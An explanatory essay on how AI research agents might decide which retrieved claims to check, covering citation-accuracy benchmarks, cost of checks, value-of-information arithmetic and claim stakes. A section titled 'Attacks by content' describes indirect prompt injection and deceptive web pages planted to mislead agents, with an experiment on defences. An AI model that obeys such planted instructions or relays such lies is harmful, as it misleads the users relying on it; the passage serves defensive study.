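# How much checking an AI agent should give each claim it retrieves

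## Retrieved claims, the ways to check them and what each check costs

A large language model writes from patterns it learned in training, so its knowledge stops at the date of its training data and includes that data's errors. Developers connect models to search engines and document stores so that answers can draw on newly fetched pages. Those pages also contain errors, and a system that uses hundreds of them for one answer cannot examine every claim closely. Some rule, either written by a person or learned in training, determines which claims the system examines further and for how long.

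The simplest arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds the passages in a fixed collection that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this single pass with agentic search, where the model plans its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. The "deep research" products of OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others run that loop for longer and return a report with citations. Designs differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *QUEST* (2026), which introduces a family of open models for this work, lists producing citations that a reader can verify as one of the three abilities that define such a system.

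An agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing searches and other tool calls before it answers or acts. A retrieved claim is a statement of fact that the agent takes from a page, document or tool output rather than recalls from training. A check is any step toward finding out whether a retrieved claim is true. A verification policy is the rule, stated or learned, that the agent uses to decide which claims to check, how, and for how long.

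In an invented case, a hospital is choosing an infusion pump, which delivers fluid or medication into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate, and a buyer asks an agent for a memo on one model. The agent retrieves four claims. According to the maker's website, the company began in 1994. A trade-news page reports that the maker recalled the pump last month. A distributor's data sheet lists a maximum flow rate of 1,200 millilitres per hour. A study paid for by the maker finds that the pump sounds fewer alarms than its main rival, but nurses at another hospital have published counts that suggest the opposite.

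The hospital loses almost nothing if the founding year is wrong, but if the flow rate is wrong, a ward may find in an emergency that its pump is too slow. These two claims differ in their stakes, meaning the loss that follows if the agent or its user relies on a false claim. The recall stands out for its novelty, which is how far a claim departs from what the agent already has reason to expect, because nothing in the model's training gave it reason to expect a recall last month. The alarm comparison stands out for its contestedness, which is how much informed sources disagree.

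### Match, reliability and truth

Suppose the memo gives the pump's maximum flow rate as 1,200 millilitres per hour and cites the distributor's data sheet. A reader can ask whether the sheet contains that figure, whether this distributor's sheets are usually right, and whether the pump reaches that rate. These questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse. The agent may copy the number correctly from a sheet for last year's model, or misread the sheet and happen to give the right number. Even a careful distributor occasionally makes a typing error.

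A cited page often fails even to support the sentence that cites it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research queries, split the reports into pairs of sentence and link, and scored each pair three ways. For the frontier models, the link opened more than 94% of the time and the page was on topic more than 80% of the time. The page supported the specific facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. This last score is called "Fact Check", but a false sentence that agrees with a false page would pass.

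Those figures may be somewhat low, because the scoring software treats a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, including some that the link may not relate to. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites higher rates from another benchmark, where the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models, questions and judges all differed, so the true rate for any given product is hard to determine from outside.

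A perfect match would still leave the other two questions open. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, object to using citation checks as a test of truth because the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Citation checks also skip sentences without citations, which in a long report are often the ones where the agent combined several documents. Scoring the report as a whole doesn't solve these problems either, because a report can do well on overall quality while its individual citations remain unverifiable (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026).

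### The range of checks

Checks run from free to very expensive, roughly in the order below.

| Check | What the agent does | In the pump memo |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Uses the claim as it stands | Repeats the founding year from the maker's website |
| Reread | Compares its own sentence with the page again | Confirms the figure of 1,200 and its unit on the data sheet |
| Look up the publisher | Searches for what others have written about the site or author | Finds out who runs the trade-news page |
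| Search for independent evidence | Looks for sources that arrived at the claim separately | Looks for measurements of the flow rate by a testing laboratory |
| Trace to the primary source | Follows the claim back to the record, study or witness that first established it | Opens the regulator's recall notice |
| Recompute | Works out the result again from the underlying records | Recounts alarms from both hospitals' pump logs |
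| Ask a person | Sends the claim to someone with the knowledge or the access | Writes to the hospital's own equipment engineer |

Rereading the source helps the agent judge only whether the claim matches what the source says, and looking up the publisher helps it judge only whether the source is reliable. Checks that take more work help it judge whether the claim is true, as long as it doesn't count echoes as evidence. An echo is a page that repeats a claim from elsewhere without adding evidence, and a search for the recall may return twenty of them.

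Accepting a claim unchecked costs nothing at the time, and rereading its source costs very little. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, a model compares each claim with the two most relevant chunks of the source document, for about 95 cents per thousand claims. It judges 77% of ordinary claims correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on how the agent rereads. *PaperAsk* (2025) tested chat models on claims about scientific papers, giving them the papers' web addresses. GPT-5 failed 12% of the time with three claims in a request and 72% of the time with ten. With the full text of the papers in the model's input, failures at three claims fell to between 1% and 3%. The web tools had apparently been retrieving other pages along with the paper.

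An agent that looks beyond the retrieved page has to pay for searches, and their price varies widely. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) priced a search at 2.5 cents and estimated that an agent's fact-check of one article cost about 18 cents, roughly two thirds of it for four or five searches. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system for claims that come with pictures, spent 0.3 cents on an image search and 1.3 cents per claim on the model, which took in about 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *ClaimCheck* (2025) puts the cost per claim at three cents for GPT-4o with web search and one cent for its own pipeline of smaller models. Looking up a publisher takes a search or two and a short read, so its cost should be near the bottom of this range. Checking the same claim repeatedly costs more. In *CoVer*'s (2026) comparison, increasing the average number of model calls per claim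 from one to 5.34 for a checker named FIRE raised its estimated cost about five and a half times.

The cost jumps again when the agent has to read whole documents, as it must to trace a claim through a chain of papers to the original study. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues built a checker that plans searches, summarises the documents it finds and then runs detailed follow-up queries on each one. It used about 517,000 input tokens per claim, at $1.16, and correctly judged 83.4% of claims from research reports. Older checkers that rely mostly on search-result extracts cost next to nothing and scored between 52.5% and 58.5% on the same claims. Verifying ten related claims together cut the new checker's cost to 21 cents a claim, but its accuracy fell to 76.3%. A larger search budget raised a rival system's cost from 18 to 28 cents a claim, but its accuracy slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%.

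So the most thorough automated check here costs about 1,200 times as much as the cheapest reread. Model prices go out of date quickly, but a gap this wide will probably persist even if prices fall a lot.

The effort needed for recomputation is harder to estimate. The calculation itself may take seconds, but getting the pump logs from two hospitals could take months, and the agent would still have to decide what counts as one alarm.

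Human checking is slow and less accurate than one might hope. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 readers checking data-driven articles averaged 24.3 minutes and six verdicts per session, or about four minutes per verdict. For the harder claims in *DeepFact*, specialists and in-house annotators together spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of review. Specialists with doctoral-level training, working alone and within their own fields, correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims. Most of the set was planted errors, so at least half of their mistakes must have been false claims they accepted. When they audited an agent's verdict and evidence over three further rounds, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. An agent that asks a person for help should evidently send its evidence with the question. Newsroom checks can involve several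 people as well as more time. Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*, an account of daily work at the British fact-checking organisation, describes each piece going back and forth between writer and reviewer, and then again with a subeditor.

### Errors that checking adds

A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this on 2,526 bibliographic references, some genuine and others fabricated or altered. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13% of the genuine references in a May 2026 run. With a lookup tool that it could call up to five times per reference, it caught 99% of the bad references but wrongly flagged 43% of the genuine ones. False flags increased because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, and every database lacks some real papers.

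This matters more when false claims are rare. Suppose 2% of references in submitted papers are fabricated, the rate that Kim and colleagues regard as realistic. Out of 10,000 references, the checker with lookups would catch 198 of the 200 fabrications and wrongly flag about 4,200 genuine references. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct, and a person would have to review them all.

Results were much better when a rule-based program first settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a model. This combination caught 99% of bad entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. Kim and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. The lesson about missing records still applies to the pump memo. If the agent finds no recall in one regulator's database, the notice may be in another country's database or not yet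 posted.

More searching can also make citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of sentences that the cited page supported fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They suspect that the models lose track of which fact came from which page. An agent that retrieves more pages still needs to check particular claims.

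### Attacks by content

Some web pages contain deliberate lies. Security researchers have long worried about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent carries them out. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that an attacker can simply lie instead. For example, a ticket seller's page might falsely promise to refund 90% of the fare after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest fare would then buy there, and a filter for hidden commands would not catch the lie. Since true and false promises look alike on the page, the agent needs evidence from elsewhere.

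Schlichtkrull proposes a defence in five steps, adapted from automated fact-checking.

1. Claim prioritisation: the agent decides which claims deserve a full check.
2. Evidence retrieval: it gathers material that supports or refutes them.
3. Source criticism: it assesses who is behind the original page and behind the new evidence.
4. Veracity analysis: it decides whether to believe the claim, with a defined course of action for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
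5. Communication: it explains to the user what it accepted or rejected, and why.

An agent should first decide which claims most need checking, because gathering evidence takes a lot of work. Some claims have such low stakes, or are so nearly certain, that a quick test is enough. Human fact-checkers already rank claims by how much they merit a check. The agent can start by searching for earlier checks, since misleading claims tend to recur and somebody may already have checked this one. Full Fact also reuses earlier checks, and its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* takes its title from a shared file of earlier claims and verdicts, which had reached that length by polling day.

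To measure the danger, Schlichtkrull used a language model to help write 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each one, a search has returned a deceptive document, and the agent must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Schlichtkrull tested nineteen models under four conditions: with no aid, with a sentence refuting the document, with a critical background note on its source, and with both.

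| Condition | Share of false documents passed on, mean of 19 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| With a fact-check | 39% | 3% to 77% |
| With a source warning | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| With both | 5% | 0% to 32% |

The models did worst on fake charities. Unaided, 18 of the 19 relayed all ten, and the other relayed nine. Larger models were not reliably more careful than smaller ones from the same family.

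The experiment shows that models can use a good warning, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could produce one. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and background notes, which were always correct, whereas by his own account the best automated fact-checkers at the time got 60% to 65% of real-world claims right. All 60 documents were deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the test could not measure how many honest pages the same warnings would lead models to reject. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment did not test the first step in the pipeline, because every document in the aided conditions received its warning regardless of the stakes.

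### Lateral reading

The source warning had a larger effect than the refutation, although it often takes less effort to obtain. The way professional fact-checkers work is consistent with this finding. In *Lateral Reading*, a 2017 working paper whose journal version appeared in 2019, Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud.

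In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two articles on school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that split off over adoption by same-sex couples and whose website looks equally official. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Many historians had read the College's page carefully and were reassured by its references to real journals.

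The fact-checkers left the page after 32 seconds on average and opened new browser tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One spent eight seconds on the site before searching for the group's name, and returned to the article more than a minute later knowing what to look for. On a second task, all ten fact-checkers traced an article about the minimum wage to the public relations firm behind it, in 3 minutes 25 seconds on average. Six historians also traced it to the firm, but took 6 minutes.

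The sample of forty-five people was small, and the researchers had picked sites whose appearance misleads, which is where lateral reading can help most. The result still matters for agents because rereading a page more closely, the easiest check for an agent to do, did not work for the historians. In the pump memo, spending a minute on who runs the trade-news page may save the agent a long search. A minute on the alarm study would reveal that the maker funded it, but the agent would still need the alarm counts to tell the hospital which pump sounds fewer alarms.

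## When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the agent does with the claim. If a memo on an infusion pump gives the manufacturer's founding year, and the agent would keep the year no matter what it found, looking it up gains nothing. Ronald Howard formalized this idea in 1966 as the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. The agent can compare that improvement with the effort of checking.

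### One claim and one check

Suppose the agent can either use a claim or drop it, and has one kind of check available. The choice depends on six quantities.

- p is the probability that the claim is false.
- L is the loss if the agent uses a false claim.
- G is the loss if the agent drops a true claim.
- s is the chance that the check catches a false claim.
- f is the chance that the check wrongly flags a true claim.
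- c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L and G.

Using the claim unchecked costs pL on average, and dropping it unchecked costs (1 − p)G. The agent takes the cheaper option, so its expected cost without a check is

min(pL, (1 − p)G).

Now suppose the agent runs the check and follows the result. It loses L if the claim is false and the check misses it, which has probability p(1 − s). It loses G if the claim is true and the check flags it, which has probability (1 − p)f. It pays c in every case, so the expected cost is

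p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fG + c.

The agent should check when the second amount is smaller than the first. The table shows five cases with s = 0.8, f = 0.05, G = 10 and c = 1. If the units are dollars, the check costs about as much as the most thorough automated check described earlier.

| p | L | Use unchecked | Drop unchecked | Check and follow the result | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 3.45 | Check |
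| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.55 | Use |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.75 | Check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 1.975 | Drop |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 11.25 | Drop |

The last row shows that a check can fail to change the agent's decision even when the agent is least sure, at p = 0.5. If the loss is 100 for using a false claim and 10 for dropping a true one, the agent should drop a claim with even odds of being false. A pass from this check would lower the probability of falsehood only to 17%, which is still high enough that the agent should drop the claim.

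Checking helps most when using a claim and dropping it have about the same expected value. The two are equal when p = G/(G + L), which is 9% for L = 100 and 67% for L = 5. At those points, the net benefit of checking is 5.8 and 1.5 respectively. The benefit shrinks as p moves away from them in either direction, and it reaches zero at 1.9% and 29% for L = 100, and at 33% and 81% for L = 5. Outside those limits, the agent should use or drop the claim without checking it.

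The formula also gives a quick first test. Even a perfect check can save no more than min(pL, (1 − p)G), the expected loss from deciding without it. In the second row that amount is 0.5, so a check that costs 1 cannot be worthwhile, and the agent can skip it without knowing s or f.

The same formula applies to the false alarms that Kim and colleagues found in reference checking. Suppose again that 2% of references are bad, with L = 100 and G = 10. Using every reference unchecked would give an average loss of 2 per reference. Following the model with lookups would give an average loss of 4.2 even if running it were free, nearly all of it from genuine references that the model flagged. Kim and colleagues' combination of a rule-based program and a model would reduce the average loss to about 0.4, not counting the check itself, so the check would be worth up to 1.6 per reference.

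A check can also fail because no evidence it could find would settle the claim. In *Stop or Clarify?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) object to systems that search again whenever they are unsure, since more retrieval cannot fix some low-confidence cases. Their system estimates the risk of stopping, adds the benefit that similar searches brought in the past, and subtracts a penalty for searching again. This resembles the formula above, but it treats the loss from a wrong verdict as the same for every claim, and an agent writing the pump memo would need to let that loss vary.

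### Checking the same claim again

After one check, the agent has a new value of p and can use it to decide whether another check is worthwhile. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis faced a version of this problem during the Second World War, as analysts in a statistical research group at Columbia University. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how their problem led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the results so far determine whether to collect more data.

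Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, here that the claim is false and that it is true. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the claim is false by their probability if it is true. The tester judges the claim false if this ratio rises above an upper threshold, judges it true if the ratio falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

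The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is false divided by the probability that it is true. With the check above, a flag multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 16. A pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.21. Working backwards from the costs, with p = 0.1 and L = 100, the agent should use the claim once the probability that it is false falls below about 1.5%, and drop it once that probability rises above about 77%.

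Suppose the first check flags the claim. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, which is between the thresholds, so the agent checks again by a separate route. This time the claim passes and the probability falls to 27%. A third check flags it, the probability rises to 86%, and the agent drops the claim. If the claim had passed the first two checks, the probability would have fallen to 2.3% and then to 0.5%, and the agent would then have used it.

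Being free to check again changes the answer for some claims that a single check could not help.

| L | Range of p worth checking, one check available | Range of p worth checking, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% to 81% | 33% to 83% |
| 100 | 1.9% to 29% | 1.5% to 77% |

The claim with p = 0.5 and L = 100 now falls inside the range. One check could not change the agent's decision, because it would drop the claim even after a pass. Two passes lower the probability that the claim is false to about 4%, which is low enough for the agent to use it. Checking up to twice and using the claim only if it passes both times has an expected cost of 4.06, compared with 5 for dropping it at once. With no limit on checks, the expected cost falls to about 3.1.

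A rule that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes this weakness and proves that whenever gathering evidence is worthwhile under the one-step rule, it is also worthwhile under the best possible policy. An agent can therefore trust the rule when it calls for a check, but should be more careful when it calls for stopping.

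How much this matters depends on the problem. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Yet their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. In the table above, the one-step rule does almost no harm at L = 5 but a great deal at L = 100.

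Wald's test doesn't limit the number of checks, so alternating flags and passes could in principle keep it going for a long time. Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy the average number of checks cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one check. For the claim with p = 0.1 and L = 100, that limit is nine. The lecture notes *Sequential hypothesis testing* show that if the agent has a fixed number of checks left, the two thresholds move toward each other as it uses them up. The one-check column in the table corresponds to the last stage, when one check remains.

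All of this assumes that the checks make errors independently. Three sources that repeat one press release count as one observation, so multiplying the odds three times would make the agent overconfident. Counting a second reading of the same data sheet as a new check would do the same.

### Many claims and one budget

A long report contains hundreds of claims, and the agent usually has a fixed amount of time or money to check them. The obvious method is to divide the net benefit of each check by the time or money it takes, then work down from the highest ratio until the budget runs out. If the claims are independent and each check takes a small share of the budget, this comes close to the best selection.

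Choosing checks by how much they save per unit of budget can give a worse result when one check uses a large share of the budget. Suppose the agent has a budget of 4. One check saves 5.55 and uses 1, a second saves 0.75 and uses 1, and a third saves 8 and uses 4. The agent takes the first check because it has the best ratio. Too little budget then remains for the third, so the agent takes the second, for a total saving of 6.3. It would have saved 8 by running only the third check.

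Claims that depend on one another cause more serious problems. Suppose a recommendation is safe only if two separate claims are both true, and each has a 30% chance of being false. The loss is 100 if the agent acts on the recommendation when either claim is false, 10 if it withholds the recommendation when both are true, and 1 for a perfect check of either claim.

Without checks, the agent should withhold the recommendation, for an expected loss of 4.9. If it checks one claim and finds it true, the other still has a 30% chance of being false, so the agent should still withhold. An agent that scores each check separately would therefore give both a negative value and run neither. But if the agent checks the first claim, and checks the second only if the first is true, it never makes the wrong choice. Its expected loss is then 1.7, all from checking, which is 3.2 less than with no checks.

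Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such pieces of information complements, because each is worth more when the agent has the other. Their example is the temperature and the dew point, which predict rain well only together. Pieces of information are substitutes when each is worth less once the agent has the other, as with a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. Two checks on pages that draw on the same study are substitutes.

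For substitutes, Chen and Waggoner show that efficient methods can find a selection worth at least 63% of the best one the budget allows. For complements, they prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value in general. Similarly, Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give efficient exact methods for networks whose variables form a chain, but show that the problem becomes intractable for only slightly more complicated networks.

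An agent can't always decide which option to investigate first by scoring each one separately, even when the options are unrelated, because the best order can depend on the value of another option. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent must pick one of three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second either 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Finding out the true worth of the first or second reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should investigate the first option before the second. If the third is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, because it has a good fallback if the second turns out badly.

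An agent can reduce these problems by grouping claims before it ranks them. If two claims support one recommendation, it can treat them as a single item that takes the combined effort of checking both. It can also count pages that share a source as one. Grouping takes some work, but much less than searching through every possible set of checks.

Ranking can still be very useful when claims are mostly separate. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, considers a system that looks quickly at K records but can fully check only B of them. If the system chose those B at random, its expected success rate would equal the share of records worth checking. The quick look can raise that rate by at most about 0.59 × √(JK/B), where J measures, in bits, how much the look reveals about whether a record is worth checking. If 5% of 1,000 records are worth checking, the system can check 20, and J is only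 0.01, the success rate could rise from 5% to as much as 47%.

That figure is an upper bound. The paper shows that ranking and checking the top B achieves the same kind of growth only if the claims are independent and a few records score far above the rest. If the scores are close together, looking at more records adds little.

### The cost of deciding what to check

The formula needs values for p and L, which an agent usually has to guess. Some errors in these guesses do no harm. With L = 100 and one check available, for example, the agent should check if p is 3% and also if p is 25%. Near the lower limit, the decision depends mostly on the product pL. With the check used here, an agent inclined to use a claim should start checking when pL is a little under 2, whether the loss is small and likely or large and unlikely. An agent that overestimates p by a factor of three and underestimates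 L by the same factor will therefore still get roughly the right answer.

Larger errors are common, however. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model how confident it was in its answers to factual questions. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A simple statistical correction, fitted on other questions, reduced the difference to about 3 points. An error of 62 points would make the formula useless, so an agent needs a way to estimate p that doesn't rely on asking itself.

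The same paper suggests that the decision rule is less of an obstacle. In one task, a prize is in one of several boxes, and each look inside a box multiplies the eventual reward by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9, the agent should keep looking until it is more than 90% sure of a box, then guess. A small reasoning model followed the best policy when Ding and colleagues gave it the probabilities. On tasks involving retrieval and computer files, models that weren't given the probabilities did not behave optimally, even after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes).

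Estimating p and L also takes time, and an agent could take longer to decide whether to check than to do the check. Metareasoning is the study of how a reasoner should allocate its own thinking. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, gives the example of a system that advises on a patient with breathing trouble in intensive care. More computation gives a more precise diagnosis, but the patient gets worse in the meantime, so at some point the system should act on what it has. If the patient suddenly deteriorates, a cruder method whose results improve quickly at first can become the better choice.

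Russell and Wefald, whose *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) is a standard reference in this field, judged each step of reasoning by whether it was worth its cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. The reasoner should stop and act when no further step has a positive value. An agent that retrieves claims can apply this calculation both to a search and to a minute of thought about whether to search.

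Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, also accounted for the time taken to calculate how to allocate the effort. In one example, the value of a result rises toward 1 as the system works on it, but by less each second. If each second of delay subtracts 0.04, the ideal time to work is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If each second subtracts 0.08, the ideal time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. They assumed that finding the ideal time takes a hundredth of a second. If it took a full second in the second case, it would subtract 0.08, several times the net value.

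One could then ask how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. To stop this regress, Horvitz set a limit based on experience. Exact metareasoning is intractable anyway, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that doing some metareasoning can work better than doing none or trying to find the optimum. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, likewise found that rough estimates of a measurement's value saved a lot of computation with little harm to the final decision.

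The agent should therefore estimate p and L more carefully when the check is more expensive. Rereading a source can cost a tenth of a cent, and a model call to decide whether to reread it might cost as much, so the agent may as well reread everything it plans to cite. If a check takes a dollar of computation or half an hour of a specialist's time, the agent should first consider whether it is worthwhile.

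### Rare catastrophes

Expected cost is a weaker guide when the possible loss is enormous and very unlikely. Suppose the loss from an error in a claim is 100 million units, with G and the check as before. If the claim has a one in a million chance of being false, pL is 100, and the agent should drop the claim or check it several times. If the chance is one in a billion, pL is 0.1, and the agent should use the claim without a check. An agent probably couldn't tell these two probabilities apart by looking at a web page. One can imagine almost any claim leading to some disaster, so an agent that acted on guesses about such small probabilities could end up checking or dropping nearly everything.

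Minimising the average loss may also be the wrong goal. A company that runs an agent on a million memos can expect small losses to even out, but a patient who receives ten times the right dose gets no benefit from the memos that were correct. People who accept expected value in general can account for this with a larger L, but then the answer depends heavily on a number they have more or less chosen to produce that answer.

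Another option is to set the acceptable risk directly. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald let the investigator choose the tolerable risk of each kind of wrong decision, and those risks determined how much evidence to collect. Suppose a hospital will not accept more than a one in 10,000 chance that a certain kind of claim is false. Starting from p = 0.1, with the same check as before, a claim would need five passes in a row. About 23% of true claims would be wrongly flagged at least once in five checks, so the hospital would have to run extra checks or lose some true claims. But it would know the risk it was accepting, and it would not have to assign a monetary value to a patient's life.

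### Fixed rules

Many organisations would rather have a rule such as "always check doses" than let an agent calculate whether each check is worthwhile. Horvitz argued that even in systems built on decision theory, a stored default can have more expected value than a freshly computed answer when time is very short. He suggested preparing advice in advance for actions that are very important, very frequent, or often needed in a hurry.

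A fixed rule also protects against errors in the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent believes that a dose from a usually reliable source has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, with L = 1,000, G = 10 and the same check. The average loss is 1 if the agent uses the dose unchecked and 1.7 if it checks, including the check itself, so the agent would skip the check. A rule that forced it to check would add 0.7 to the average loss. But if the true chance for some doses is one in a hundred, the average loss for those doses is 10 unchecked and 3.5 checked, so the rule reduces it by 6.5. Overall, the rule reduces the average loss if the agent underestimates the risk tenfold for more than about one dose in ten. That seems plausible, given how poor a model's stated confidence can be.

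Deliberate deception strengthens the case for a fixed rule. Someone who plants a false dose on a web page can also make the page look trustworthy or the dose look unimportant, which lowers the agent's estimates of p and L. If the agent has to check every dose, neither trick prevents the check. A manager can also see whether the agent followed the rule, which is much easier than disputing the agent's private estimate of p.

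The main reply is that someone still had to decide which claims belong in the rule, and that decision involved the same quantities. "Always check doses" is sensible because wrong doses tend to do a lot of harm, but it is less sensible for an agent compiling a history of medicine, where nobody will take the doses it quotes. If the rule covers hundreds of such claims, checking them uses money that could have gone to checking a doubtful claim outside the rule. The rule also doesn't define a check, so an agent could comply by rereading the page that contains the wrong dose.

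Rules can also miss cases they were meant to cover. A filter that looks for milligrams may miss "two tablets at night", and it would miss the pump's flow rate, though a wrong rate can harm a patient in much the same way. The agent needs some judgement about stakes to recognise such cases.

These objections seem to favour using a rule as a minimum. People can calculate in advance which check to require for a few kinds of claim where a mistake would be serious and the agent's estimates are likely to be poor. The agent can use its own estimates to add checks or to decide which other claims to check, but not to skip a required check. If required checks on harmless claims use up much of the budget, the people who wrote the rule can narrow it.

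## How the stakes of a claim should change the checking

The stakes of a claim, L in the earlier formula, are the loss if the agent or its user relies on the claim and it is false. They don't depend on how likely the claim is to be false, so a claim can have very high stakes and still need no check. For example, a wrong figure for the boiling point of water could ruin a hospital's sterilising routine, but the correct figure is so well known that an agent has little reason to look it up.

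*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) is a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions that judges how harmful a claim would be if wrong separately from whether the cited excerpt supports it. To score harm, a rater imagines that the claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it, then rates the result from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). An unsupported claim with a harm score of 5 lowers an answer's score about fifty times as much as one with a harm score of 1. The paper gives drug doses as an example of a high-risk claim and the year of a cited study as an example of a low-risk one.

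The stakes of a claim depend on the harm an error could do, though people easily confuse them with importance to the topic, public attention or controversy. The date of the first patent is central to a history of the infusion pump, but an error of one year is unlikely to hurt anyone. Millions of people may read a false rumour about an actor's divorce without doing anything differently. Scholars can argue for a century over who wrote a play without harming its audience. Nobody disputes how many micrograms are in a milligram, but an agent that gets it wrong could cause an overdose.

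### What makes the loss large

The loss from a false claim depends first on how much the conclusion rests on it. Suppose the hospital's memo recommends a pump for several reasons, and if its alarm counts are wrong, the recommendation will be wrong one time in five. If buying the wrong pump costs the hospital $50,000, the stakes of the alarm counts are a fifth of that, or $10,000.

The stakes fall to $2,000 if the supplier will take the pumps back and refund $40,000, since the hospital can then undo most of the mistake. But the refund only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time, and a wrong flow rate may go unnoticed until an emergency in which it matters.

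How carefully an agent checks a claim should also depend on who bears the loss if the claim is wrong. A hospital's buyer can accept a risk to the hospital's budget, but the patients never read the agent's memo and had no say in how carefully the agent checked it. The agent should be slower to accept a risk on their behalf. How much slower is an ethical choice that the organisation running the agent should make in advance.

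Small losses add up when many people rely on the same output. If 100,000 people read a wrong closing time and lose twenty minutes each, they lose about 33,000 hours in total. The agent can check the closing time once, store the result and reuse it for every reader.

An agent should check every claim about how to vote on the local election office's website, even if it is already 99% sure. A voter who asks when the polls close will probably act on the answer alone, and nobody can undo a mistake after they close. Thousands of other voters may be asking the same thing that week. The check usually takes one visit to the site.

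### The same claim in different uses

The stakes of a claim depend on how it will be used. A student might ask for a drug's maximum daily dose to study for a quiz, while a nurse asks for the same figure to fill in a patient's chart. The agent finds the same page for both and has the same reason to trust it. If the figure is wrong, the student loses a mark, but the patient may suffer serious kidney damage. An agent that stored one harm score for each sentence would misjudge the stakes in one of these cases.

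Other claims look trivial, but everything that comes after depends on them. Early in its search for the pump memo, the agent might read that the hospital's model is the "B" version. It then looks up the flow rate, the recall and the alarm counts for version B. If the hospital is buying version A, all of those findings describe the wrong pump.

To catch this, the agent can start from its recommendation, list what each step rests on, and trace the possible loss back to the earliest claim. It shouldn't simply add up the losses from the three later errors, because if any one of them would lead to the same bad purchase, the hospital loses that money only once. The agent often doesn't know at the start which claims it will build on, so it should go through the list again before it finishes.

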